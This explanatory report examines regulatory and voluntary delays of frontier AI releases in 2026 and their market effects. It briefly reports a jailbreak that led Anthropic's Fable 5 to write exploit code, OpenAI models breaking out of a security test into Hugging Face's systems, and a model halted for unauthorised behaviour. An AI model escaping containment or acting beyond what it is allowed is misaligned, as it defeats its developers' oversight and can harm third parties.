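# Regulatory delay of frontier AI releases: effects on markets and on the spread of capabilities

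## What counts as a regulatory delay, and which rules can cause one?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and in the United States those companies long decided for themselves when to release a finished model. That began to change in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. According to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq (2026), such models led the White House, which had resisted AI regulation, to ask for early access to them. The federal government has since forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models for almost three weeks, and two bills, one introduced in Congress and one in draft, would create a legal power to suspend a model.

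A regulatory delay is the time that a law, an official order or a nominally voluntary arrangement with a government adds before people can use a model. Companies also hold models back by choice, which is hard to distinguish from regulatory delay when they do so because they expect a rule. Whether a rule can delay a release depends largely on when in the model's life it applies.

### From training to release

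Training a model is a very large computation over text and other data that sets the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Lawmakers usually decide which models to cover by the size of this computation, commonly with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations. A rule that applies before or during training can prevent the model from existing.

The next stage is internal use, when the developer's own staff work with the new model before any customer sees it, increasingly to write code and run experiments for its successor. A ban on release doesn't restrict this work, so the company's private capabilities can keep growing during the delay. A rule must explicitly cover internal use to slow that growth, and few do.

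Many developers then give the model to selected outsiders, a practice known as staged release. Anthropic did this with Mythos in April 2026 so that partners could strengthen their defences against cyberattack before the technology spread, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A government can intervene at this stage by asking to see the model before the partners do, or by helping to choose them.

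General release is the point at which any ordinary customer can use the model. The model usually still runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can switch off access if an authority demands it. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download and run the model, and no order to the developer will bring the copies back. A rule about open weights therefore has to take effect before publication.

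### Holds, pauses and waiting periods

A hold keeps a finished model from general release, and a pause stops the training or development of models. People often use the words interchangeably in debate, but a hold keeps customers from using a model that already exists, while a pause also postpones the models that would have followed. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) contrasts a pause with "pacing", by which advocates mean choosing how fast development proceeds. He considers a ban on deploying new models, which is in effect a hold, a blunt way to do this. He thinks the methods worth preparing are limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that a developer must clear before going further, and caps on how much progress may happen in a given time.

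Holds differ in how they end. A fixed waiting period ends on a known date whatever anyone finds, so a company can plan around it, but it may end with a serious problem unsolved. An approval requirement bars release until an authority agrees, so it has no set end date. Its length depends on the regulator's staff and standards and on how many times the developer has to come back with a better answer. If the authority has only a power to block, the developer can release the model unless the authority builds a case in time to stop it.

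The effects of a delay also depend on whether it applies to one firm or all of them. An order against a single model leaves competitors free to sell theirs, and the delayed firm may permanently lose customers. A rule for every developer above a threshold spreads the burden more evenly, but only among developers the government can regulate.

Adoption is the uptake of models by people and firms, and diffusion is the spread of a capability from the developer that first has it to other developers. A hold directly reduces adoption, which causes most of its economic cost. Its safety benefit depends on diffusion, because the protection ends when another developer releases an equivalent model. Any account of delay therefore has to consider how far apart developers are in capability.

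Suppose the leading developer would release a capability today and the next developer would follow L days later. If a government holds the leader's model for D days and the follower keeps to its schedule, the capability reaches the public late by D or L days, whichever is smaller. A 90-day hold with a 60-day lag therefore delays the capability by 60 days. Followers may also slow down, because the same rule binds them or because they had been learning from the leader's released models. If a share p of the leader's delay passes through to them, the capability is delayed by the smaller of D and L + pD days. With p at one half, the same hold delays it by the full 90 days. The main benefit of a proposed hold therefore can't be calculated from D alone, because it also depends on L and p, which have to be measured.

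### The American order and the export-control route

The broadest federal arrangement for pre-release review in the United States is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave a group of agencies 60 days to set it up. The agencies were to build a classified set of tests for AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Biological weapons and loss of control play no part in this designation. Developers may give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days, and may work with officials to choose the trusted partners who receive them early.

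Under the order, the 30-day window comes before release to "other trusted partners", which is earlier than general release. Press accounts generally describe it less precisely, as a period before release. A developer could therefore give the government its model for 30 days, share it with selected security teams for two more months, and only then sell it to everyone. It could also let officials test the model during weeks when its own staff would have been testing anyway, in which case the review would add no delay. The order attaches no consequence to a bad result, and the section that creates the scheme expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

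The 30-day window replaced a 90-day review that officials had contemplated, according to Mondaq's analysis. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) reports that the White House shelved the draft with the 90-day window in May after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. But *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the draft postponed in late May as nearly identical to the order that Trump signed. The accounts agree on the postponement, but it is unclear exactly when the 90-day window was dropped.

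In August an official confirmed to CBS News that the administration had finalised the framework, but the official gave no details, so the June order remains the public statement of the terms. According to the Mondaq analysis, a developer that declines to take part risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation, so a voluntary scheme may be close to compulsory in practice.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports Anthropic's account that US export-control restrictions halted access to two of its models on 12 June, ten days after the order, and that the government lifted them on 30 June. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before controlled technology goes abroad or, in some cases, to foreign nationals inside the country. Because an online model has users everywhere, a developer that cannot reliably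 sort them by nationality or location may have to shut out everyone. The order's disclaimer does not prevent this, since it covers only the section on the voluntary framework and leaves agencies' powers under other statutes intact. Export control is the only American measure in force that has been shown to stop a frontier model, although Congress designed it to control who receives a technology, not to review AI safety.

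### China, the European Union and the American states

China comes closest to a standing approval requirement. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm. In practice, companies register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they launch. The review largely concerns content, including political content. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal development, so a Chinese company can train a model and use it in-house while registration is pending.

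The European Union's AI Act requires no official approval before a developer puts a general-purpose model on the market, but developers must document their models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can call on a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. It can therefore block a model, and the preparatory work that the Act requires may also take time. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the European regime covers more models than any US state law and more kinds of harm, including violations of rights and large-scale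 manipulation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They don't need official approval to release a model. The law can still lengthen a hold indirectly because, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill, developers face monetary penalties if they fail to honour the commitments in their own frameworks. If a company has promised not to deploy a model without certain safeguards, the state can enforce that promise. New York's RAISE Act also requires safety plans to be published and incidents to be reported, but has no approval step.

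### Proposals for a power to block

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough. He proposed a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If a model fell short, its release could be "blocked or reversed".

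Under the accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026), a developer that had completed the required paperwork and received no adverse finding could release a model without waiting for permission. This is looser than the rule in aviation, where an airliner may not carry passengers until the regulator has certified its design. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Legislators could let an agency act when an evaluation is missing or inadequate, or when an evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in place. The remedies range from fines to a ban on deploying further models until the developer has corrected the fault. Legislators could also require the agency to go to court for any of these remedies,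 bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk, or both.

Two bills have since put such powers into legal language. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. The section-by-section summary from Trahan's office (2026) describes an emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. In the autumn, the legislative tracker LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Unless it passes before the new Congress sits in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

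The other text is a 37-page discussion draft that became public in October. Anthropic acknowledged the bill through a spokesperson, who told Reuters that it represents the proposals of the company's June framework (*Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, carried by CNA). *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), published a few days later, treated the draft's origin as unverified and noted that the document doesn't name Anthropic.

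| | FRONTIER Act | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Who orders the suspension | Secretary of Commerce, on a written finding | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Harm that must be imminent | 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
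| Length | 45 days provisionally; 90 days for a final order, renewable | 45 days initially |

The numbers for casualties and damage are nearly the same, so supporters of the two texts mostly disagree about who decides and how. In the October draft, the danger must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the outside evaluators, and would have to weigh a suspension's harm to the developer, its users and the public. The draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. In a reply quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino,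 described the aim as a court-ordered block on models with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found the proposal "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Neither bill would create a routine hold like those drug companies face. Both allow a suspension only when a catastrophe is imminent, and mere uncertainty about a new model would hardly meet that standard. The October draft's outside evaluations recur every 180 days and need not coincide with a release, so a developer could release a model between two of them. Suspensions under either bill would probably be rare, and each would apply to one company.

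They might even remove a source of delay. The October draft bars every federal body other than Commerce from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* reads the FRONTIER Act as making its emergency power the only way for any federal actor, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Officials would then find it harder to justify repeating the June action, at least if they cited catastrophic risk.

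### The wait before a model helps to build the next

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, shifted the focus from releasing models to what companies do internally. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. His outline for legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and "pacing the frontier". Companies would have to complete the risk assessments before training or internally deploying an advanced model, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the fifth part as a power for regulators to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching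 safeguards. Blocking training would be a pause for the developer concerned, even if the proposal's advocates call it something else.

Amodei has also changed his emphasis on state law. The October draft would have displaced several state rules on frontier AI. In the November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas.

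The speed limit is the most novel of the five. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. The wait applies only to that use, so it need not delay general release, and the company could in principle sell the model to customers in the meantime. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which Amodei said could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. This voluntary step is closer to a short pause than to a hold.

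How much a wait of this kind would slow development is uncertain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait for each new AI model delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months in total, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. These figures depend on all the assumptions of one speculative forecasting model. The mechanism is easier to accept than the figures. During each wait, researchers keep working with the best model they have already deployed, which is only slightly weaker than the one awaiting release.

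## Which releases have been held back, and for how long?

The US government has openly delayed two frontier releases, both in the summer of 2026. Ordinary customers went without Anthropic's Fable 5 for 19 days and waited 13 days for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Companies have also chosen to hold back models or pause training, sometimes for much longer. European and Chinese rules have caused some long waits too, though mostly for chatbots and product features.

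Each hold in the table runs from the day access stopped, or from the first limited or foreign release, to the day ordinary customers could use the product. The length of a pause is the time without training.

| Release or training run | Who decided | Stated reason | Days | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, from 12 June 2026 | US Commerce Department | A way around the model's safeguards | 19 | Controls lifted 30 June, access back 1 July |
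| Mythos 5 (partners only), from 12 June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Same | 14 for the first US organisations | Partial approval on 26 June |
| GPT-5.6, from 26 June 2026 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Cybersecurity | 13 | General release on 9 July |
| Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026 | Anthropic | Cyber abilities | About 60 | Fable 5, with stronger safeguards, on 9 June |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's newest models, summer 2026 | OpenAI | Safeguards lagging behind capabilities | 14 | Partial restart, largest run still on hold |
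| GPT-6.1 Astra, from 28 September 2026 | OpenAI | Unauthorised behaviour | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, from November 2026 | Anthropic | More time for safety and security | At least 42 | Start planned for January |
| ChatGPT in Italy, from 31 March 2023 | Italian data protection authority | Privacy | 28 | OpenAI made changes, access back 28 April |
| Google's Bard in the EU, from 10 May 2023 | Google, after questions from Ireland's regulator | Privacy | 64 | Launch on 13 July |
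| Baidu's Ernie Bot in China, from 16 March 2023 | Chinese authorities | Approval for public services | 168 | Public opening on 31 August |

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. The Commerce Department's order arrived that Friday at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

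Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that it ignores its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. In its own tests, every model reproduced the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but by its account the order gave no details of the danger, so outsiders had little evidence to weigh against the tests.

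The government had a chance to object before launch. Anthropic said that testers from the government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in the preceding weeks trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. This review did not protect the company from a recall three days after launch.

The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Four days later it lifted the controls, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported technique, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Press accounts often give the length as two weeks, which is right for the first Mythos 5 users, but everyone else waited at least five days longer. Customers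 using Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services got it back slightly later, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials can test the models before broad release. This gives the government a better chance of raising objections before customers have a model. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had previously resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

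### What customers did without Fable 5

Evidence about customers is mostly anecdotal. A writer at ServeTheHome, a computer hardware site, said a development project "was stopped in its tracks". Fable 5 had been making solid progress on it, and the older Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate. Switching to an older Claude model was probably the easiest response for most people, because the order did not cover those models and using them required no new contract or software.

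Customers could also have moved to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to an open-weight model. It is unclear how many did, but the number was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. Suspending a model that firms had used for six months would test their loyalty much more. Most customers also could not switch to OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, which was released on 26 June to only a few organisations. For the last five days of the suspension, the government was therefore restricting the latest models of both companies.

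Some of the disruption continued after 1 July. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Within days of the model's return, some users complained that it had become worse. The filter may partly explain these complaints, and if so, the 19 days understate what customers lost.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

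In the second American case, the government acted before any customer had the model. On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

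*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI opened the GPT-5.6 preview to around 20 government-approved organisations on 26 June. General release followed on 9 July, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026).

Accounts differ on who made the decision. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that the administration approved the wider launch after further tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI also described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic. The official was formally correct, since the June executive order rules out mandatory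 preclearance. But OpenAI agreed to the request while the order against Anthropic was still in force, so it had good reason to think that refusing might hurt the company.

It is also hard to say how many of the 13 days the government added. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes the limited preview to the official request, but it also cites the company's own uncertainty about the model's cyber abilities as a reason for a phased release. OpenAI might have started with a short preview anyway. But its talks with officials may already have delayed the start of the preview.

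OpenAI's 13-day delay was shorter than the 30 days in the executive order, as Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* pointed out. The two periods are only roughly comparable, because the order's 30 days cover an earlier stage.

### Was the trouble the length or the unpredictability?

Most of the complaints about the two cases concerned the process. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with clear and fair procedures. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took a similar position in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. He supported a power to block models in extraordinary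 situations, but thought this decision did not follow a consistent, rules-based process. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* presented the lack of a set process as the main lesson of the affair. After the request to OpenAI, Politico described an "open-ended and confusing regulatory landscape", as quoted by Semafor.

OpenAI objected more to the prospect of further delays than to the 13-day delay itself. It called the preview a short-term step and wanted a repeatable procedure for future models, arguing that a process like this one keeps the best tools from businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems.

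One reply is that a 13-day delay matters little, because developers have often waited longer without being told to. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after spending about six months making it safer. In 2019 it took almost nine months to publish the full version of GPT-2, which it had at first considered too easy to misuse.

However, models now replace each other much faster. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already on sale by 11 September. If GPT-5.6 had gone on general sale on 26 June, it would have had at most 77 days before the next generation arrived, so the preview used up at least a sixth of that time. This is a real loss of selling time for the developer, but probably a smaller loss for the public, which could use GPT-5.5 in the meantime.

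The reply also relies on hindsight. On 12 June neither Anthropic nor its customers could tell whether Fable 5 would be back in a week, in a year or never. An order that takes effect immediately and has no end date forces a business to find a substitute at once, so the complaint about unpredictability holds even if the delay turned out to be short.

### Longer waits in China and Europe

Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, in March 2023 and opened it to the Chinese public 168 days later, at the end of August, when the authorities approved the first group of chatbots. Invited testers could use it in between. Baidu spent most of that time waiting for China's generative AI rules to take effect, which they did on 15 August, and approval came about two weeks later. The case is therefore a poor guide to how long registration takes today. For the separate algorithm filing, regulators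 have 30 working days once the documents are complete, but lawyers who handle registrations commonly quote several months for the whole procedure.

New models from established Chinese developers don't appear to wait that long. In January 2025, DeepSeek added its R1 model to its public app on the same day it published the weights. A registered service can apparently switch to a better model without repeating the whole registration process, in which case registration mainly slows newcomers.

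The closest European parallel to the June suspension is the Italian order of March 2023. Italy's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT throughout the country. It restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. More often, companies have launched late in the EU without any ban. Google opened Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU for another 64 days, while Ireland's regulator asked about privacy. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU 81 days after the United States, and Meta's assistant took about 18 months. In 2024 Meta also refused to license its new image-capable open-weight models to companies based in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

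These delays are weak evidence about the effects of the EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025. Privacy law caused several of them. In other cases the company chose its own launch date, and translation or commercial priorities may have contributed. The newest models themselves seem to reach Europe at the same time as other regions. OpenAI rolled out GPT-5.6 worldwide over about 24 hours, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users globally on a single day.

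### Holds and pauses that companies chose

Anthropic's staged release of Claude Mythos lasted longer than either government delay. The company gave the model to selected partners in April, The Information reported in June, when OpenAI took a similar course. Ordinary customers could buy Fable 5, a model with comparable abilities and heavier safeguards, about two months after the partners got Mythos. In one sense the hold continues, because Anthropic has never put a Mythos model with the lighter safeguards on general sale.

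OpenAI's slowdown in August was a pause in training. A month earlier, its models had broken out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, the company also concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold with no end date, and many research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

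Customers would hardly have noticed the two-week pause. OpenAI stressed in a newsletter that some research and training continued and that no customer products were paused. Altman still expected new models soon and said that the slowdown would affect later releases, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. GPT-6 Astra was on sale within five weeks of the 7 August finding. Pausing one kind of training for two weeks may therefore delay a later model by two weeks, by less if the company catches up, or not at all.

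Siddiqui reports that by September Altman was talking to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, a report based on the Associated Press. Unlike the August measures, the halt affected a product customers were about to receive.

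In its latest delay, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which the model learns from a mass of data, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models and put off the full internal use of one. A separate rule will require a 14-day wait before each new model may help build the next. Amodei presents such steps as a demonstration of the principles he wants in law, so they are partly meant to persuade legislators and competitors.

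### Delays that have nothing to do with safety

Models also arrive late because they aren't good enough or because the developer lacks computing power. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model it had previewed that April, after its engineers struggled to improve it enough. DeepSeek delayed its successor to R1 in 2025 when it had trouble training the model on Huawei's chips, according to the Financial Times. A shortage of computing power can also keep customers from using a model that has been released. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its capacity, Siddiqui reports.

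When a release is late because the capability is unfinished or doesn't work yet, a regulator could not have shortened the wait, and it would be wrong to attribute the lost weeks to caution.

Outsiders often can't tell the two kinds apart, though. Liu quotes Chinese internet users who suspected that "paused for safety" could become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and who asked what evidence outsiders had that OpenAI's repairs were complete. TechSpot noted that OpenAI never said when its slowdown had begun or when it would end, and questioned how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced it. If political pressure contributed, the pause was less voluntary than it looked. Anthropic's postponement is easier to check because the company announced a planned start and a minimum length, but outsiders still have to rely on the company's account.

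### How long a delay usually lasts

The holds and pauses of 2026 that have a known end lasted 13, 14, 19 and about 60 days. The US government was involved in the 13-day and 19-day cases. Both were much shorter than the 90 days that officials had considered for pre-release review, and shorter than Italy's suspension in 2023.

Those figures are probably too low as a forecast, because they leave out delays that had not ended or whose end is unclear. OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run had no restart date when the company announced the hold, and Anthropic's pretraining may slip past January. Averaging only completed delays favours short ones, since longer delays are more likely to be unfinished.

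Both American government cases also occurred within a single month, before the voluntary framework was ready, and both developers cooperated. Officials were worried about cyber misuse in both cases, and a new filter was enough to resolve their concern in Anthropic's. It is reasonable to expect a delay of roughly two to three weeks when a developer can fix the fault with a filter. No government has yet held back a model for acting against its developer's instructions, a fault that may require retraining.

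## How have share prices moved on news of delay?

Chipmakers' shares fell sharply when AI leaders first called for slower development, while software shares rose. Little is known about how investors value a hold on a finished model, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares when the US government intervened in June 2026. Most of the evidence on share prices and delay comes from two later days. On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei urged the industry to slow down, an index of chip shares fell 5.9%. On 30 November, Anthropic gave details of its training delay, and its shares rose 15.9%. Other news on both days could account for part of these moves.

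### How an event study works

An event study estimates how news affected a share's price by comparing the share's actual return with the return expected without the news. The researcher first establishes when investors learned the news, then chooses an event window, the period over which to measure the reaction. The window often runs from the day before the news, in case it leaked, to the day after. A longer window captures slower reactions but also includes more unrelated news.

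The simplest estimate of the expected return is the return of a market index over the same window. A more careful method looks at how the share moved with the index over the preceding months and fits this equation:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average return when the market is flat, and β is its sensitivity to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. If a share with an α of 0 and a β of 2 falls 5% on a day when the market falls 1%, its expected return is −2% and its abnormal return is −3%. The researcher then compares that figure with the share's usual daily moves, because a 3% move that would be unusual for a water company is routine for a newly listed technology company.

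Subtracting the market's return removes only the effect of news that moves shares in general. The effect of any other news about the company or its industry that day stays in the abnormal return. Researchers usually deal with this by averaging over many events on different dates, so that the effects of unrelated news tend to cancel out. Adding more companies on a single date helps much less, because forty chip shares that fall together on one morning reflect the same mixture of news.

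Share price reactions also depend on what investors already expect. Suppose a new rule would cut a company's value by 10%, and investors think it has a 30% chance of passing. The share price is then already about 3% lower, and it falls only about another 7% when the rule passes. An event study measures the reaction to the unexpected part of the news, so a delay that everyone expects can be costly without moving the share price on the day it is announced.

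### The holds of June 2026

Anthropic did not list until November and OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so neither had a publicly traded share price in June. Otherwise, the government's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have been a good test of how investors react to delay. It came without public warning and after the stock market had closed for the weekend, so the first reaction would have come on Monday. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold Fable 5 through their cloud services, but it was only three days old and a tiny part of their business. It is unclear whether their shares or those of chipmakers moved in response to either June case.

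By a rough calculation, the suspension's direct effect would probably have been small even on Anthropic. The company's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an analysis on a German investment site. Nineteen days of that revenue is about $2.4 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* puts the company's value at its November listing at about $1.5 trillion. Even if Anthropic had sold nothing during the suspension, the lost revenue would have been less than 0.2% of that value, and its older models stayed on sale. Any large fall in the share price would have reflected investors' fear of longer or more frequent orders in future.

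There is more academic evidence on how share prices respond to AI releases than on how they respond to AI rules. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) ranked listed US companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect. After the release of ChatGPT, shares in the more exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares in the less exposed ones. Companies that use AI may therefore also lose from a hold, and Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 let researchers test this directly. The 0.4-point estimate is a poor guide to how a short hold would affect share prices, because ChatGPT was new to most investors, whereas a hold usually leaves customers with a slightly older model.

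### Chipmakers after the call to slow down

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on Saturday 12 September. It argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Investors had the rest of the weekend to consider the essay before trading resumed.

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, was down 5.9% by Monday's close, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026). Nvidia lost 3.3%, AMD 4%, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The S&P 500 fell only 0.5%, and an index of software companies rose 3.3%. Relative to the S&P 500, chip shares lost 5.4 percentage points and software shares gained 3.8. Chip shares usually swing more than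 the market, but even if they normally moved twice as much (a β of 2), their abnormal return would be −4.9%.

Some of the biggest buyers of chips rose. In late-morning trading Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, although Amazon was down about 1.6%, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*. Meta had been down more than 1.4% in early trading, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm*. The gains at Alphabet and Meta probably lasted until the close, since they are the two largest companies in the S&P 500's communication services sector, which ended the day up 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

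Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, offered Roytburg an explanation. While AI improves quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centres to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop adding capacity and earn returns on what they have already built. Their spending then falls while revenue keeps rising, leaving them with more cash. Nvidia loses out because its revenue depends on that spending. Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which sharply increased its cash flow.

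Dan Ives, another technology analyst, thought investors were wrong to expect less spending. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other developers could use the time to catch up. He added that China was not slowing down, and the Chinese developer Z.AI had just raised another $5 billion.

Meta would gain under either argument, so its rise isn't evidence for one over the other. The arguments differ on chips, because developers who are catching up still have to buy them. Monday's prices fit Luria's account better, but even he doubted a slowdown had begun, because no company had announced a moratorium on training.

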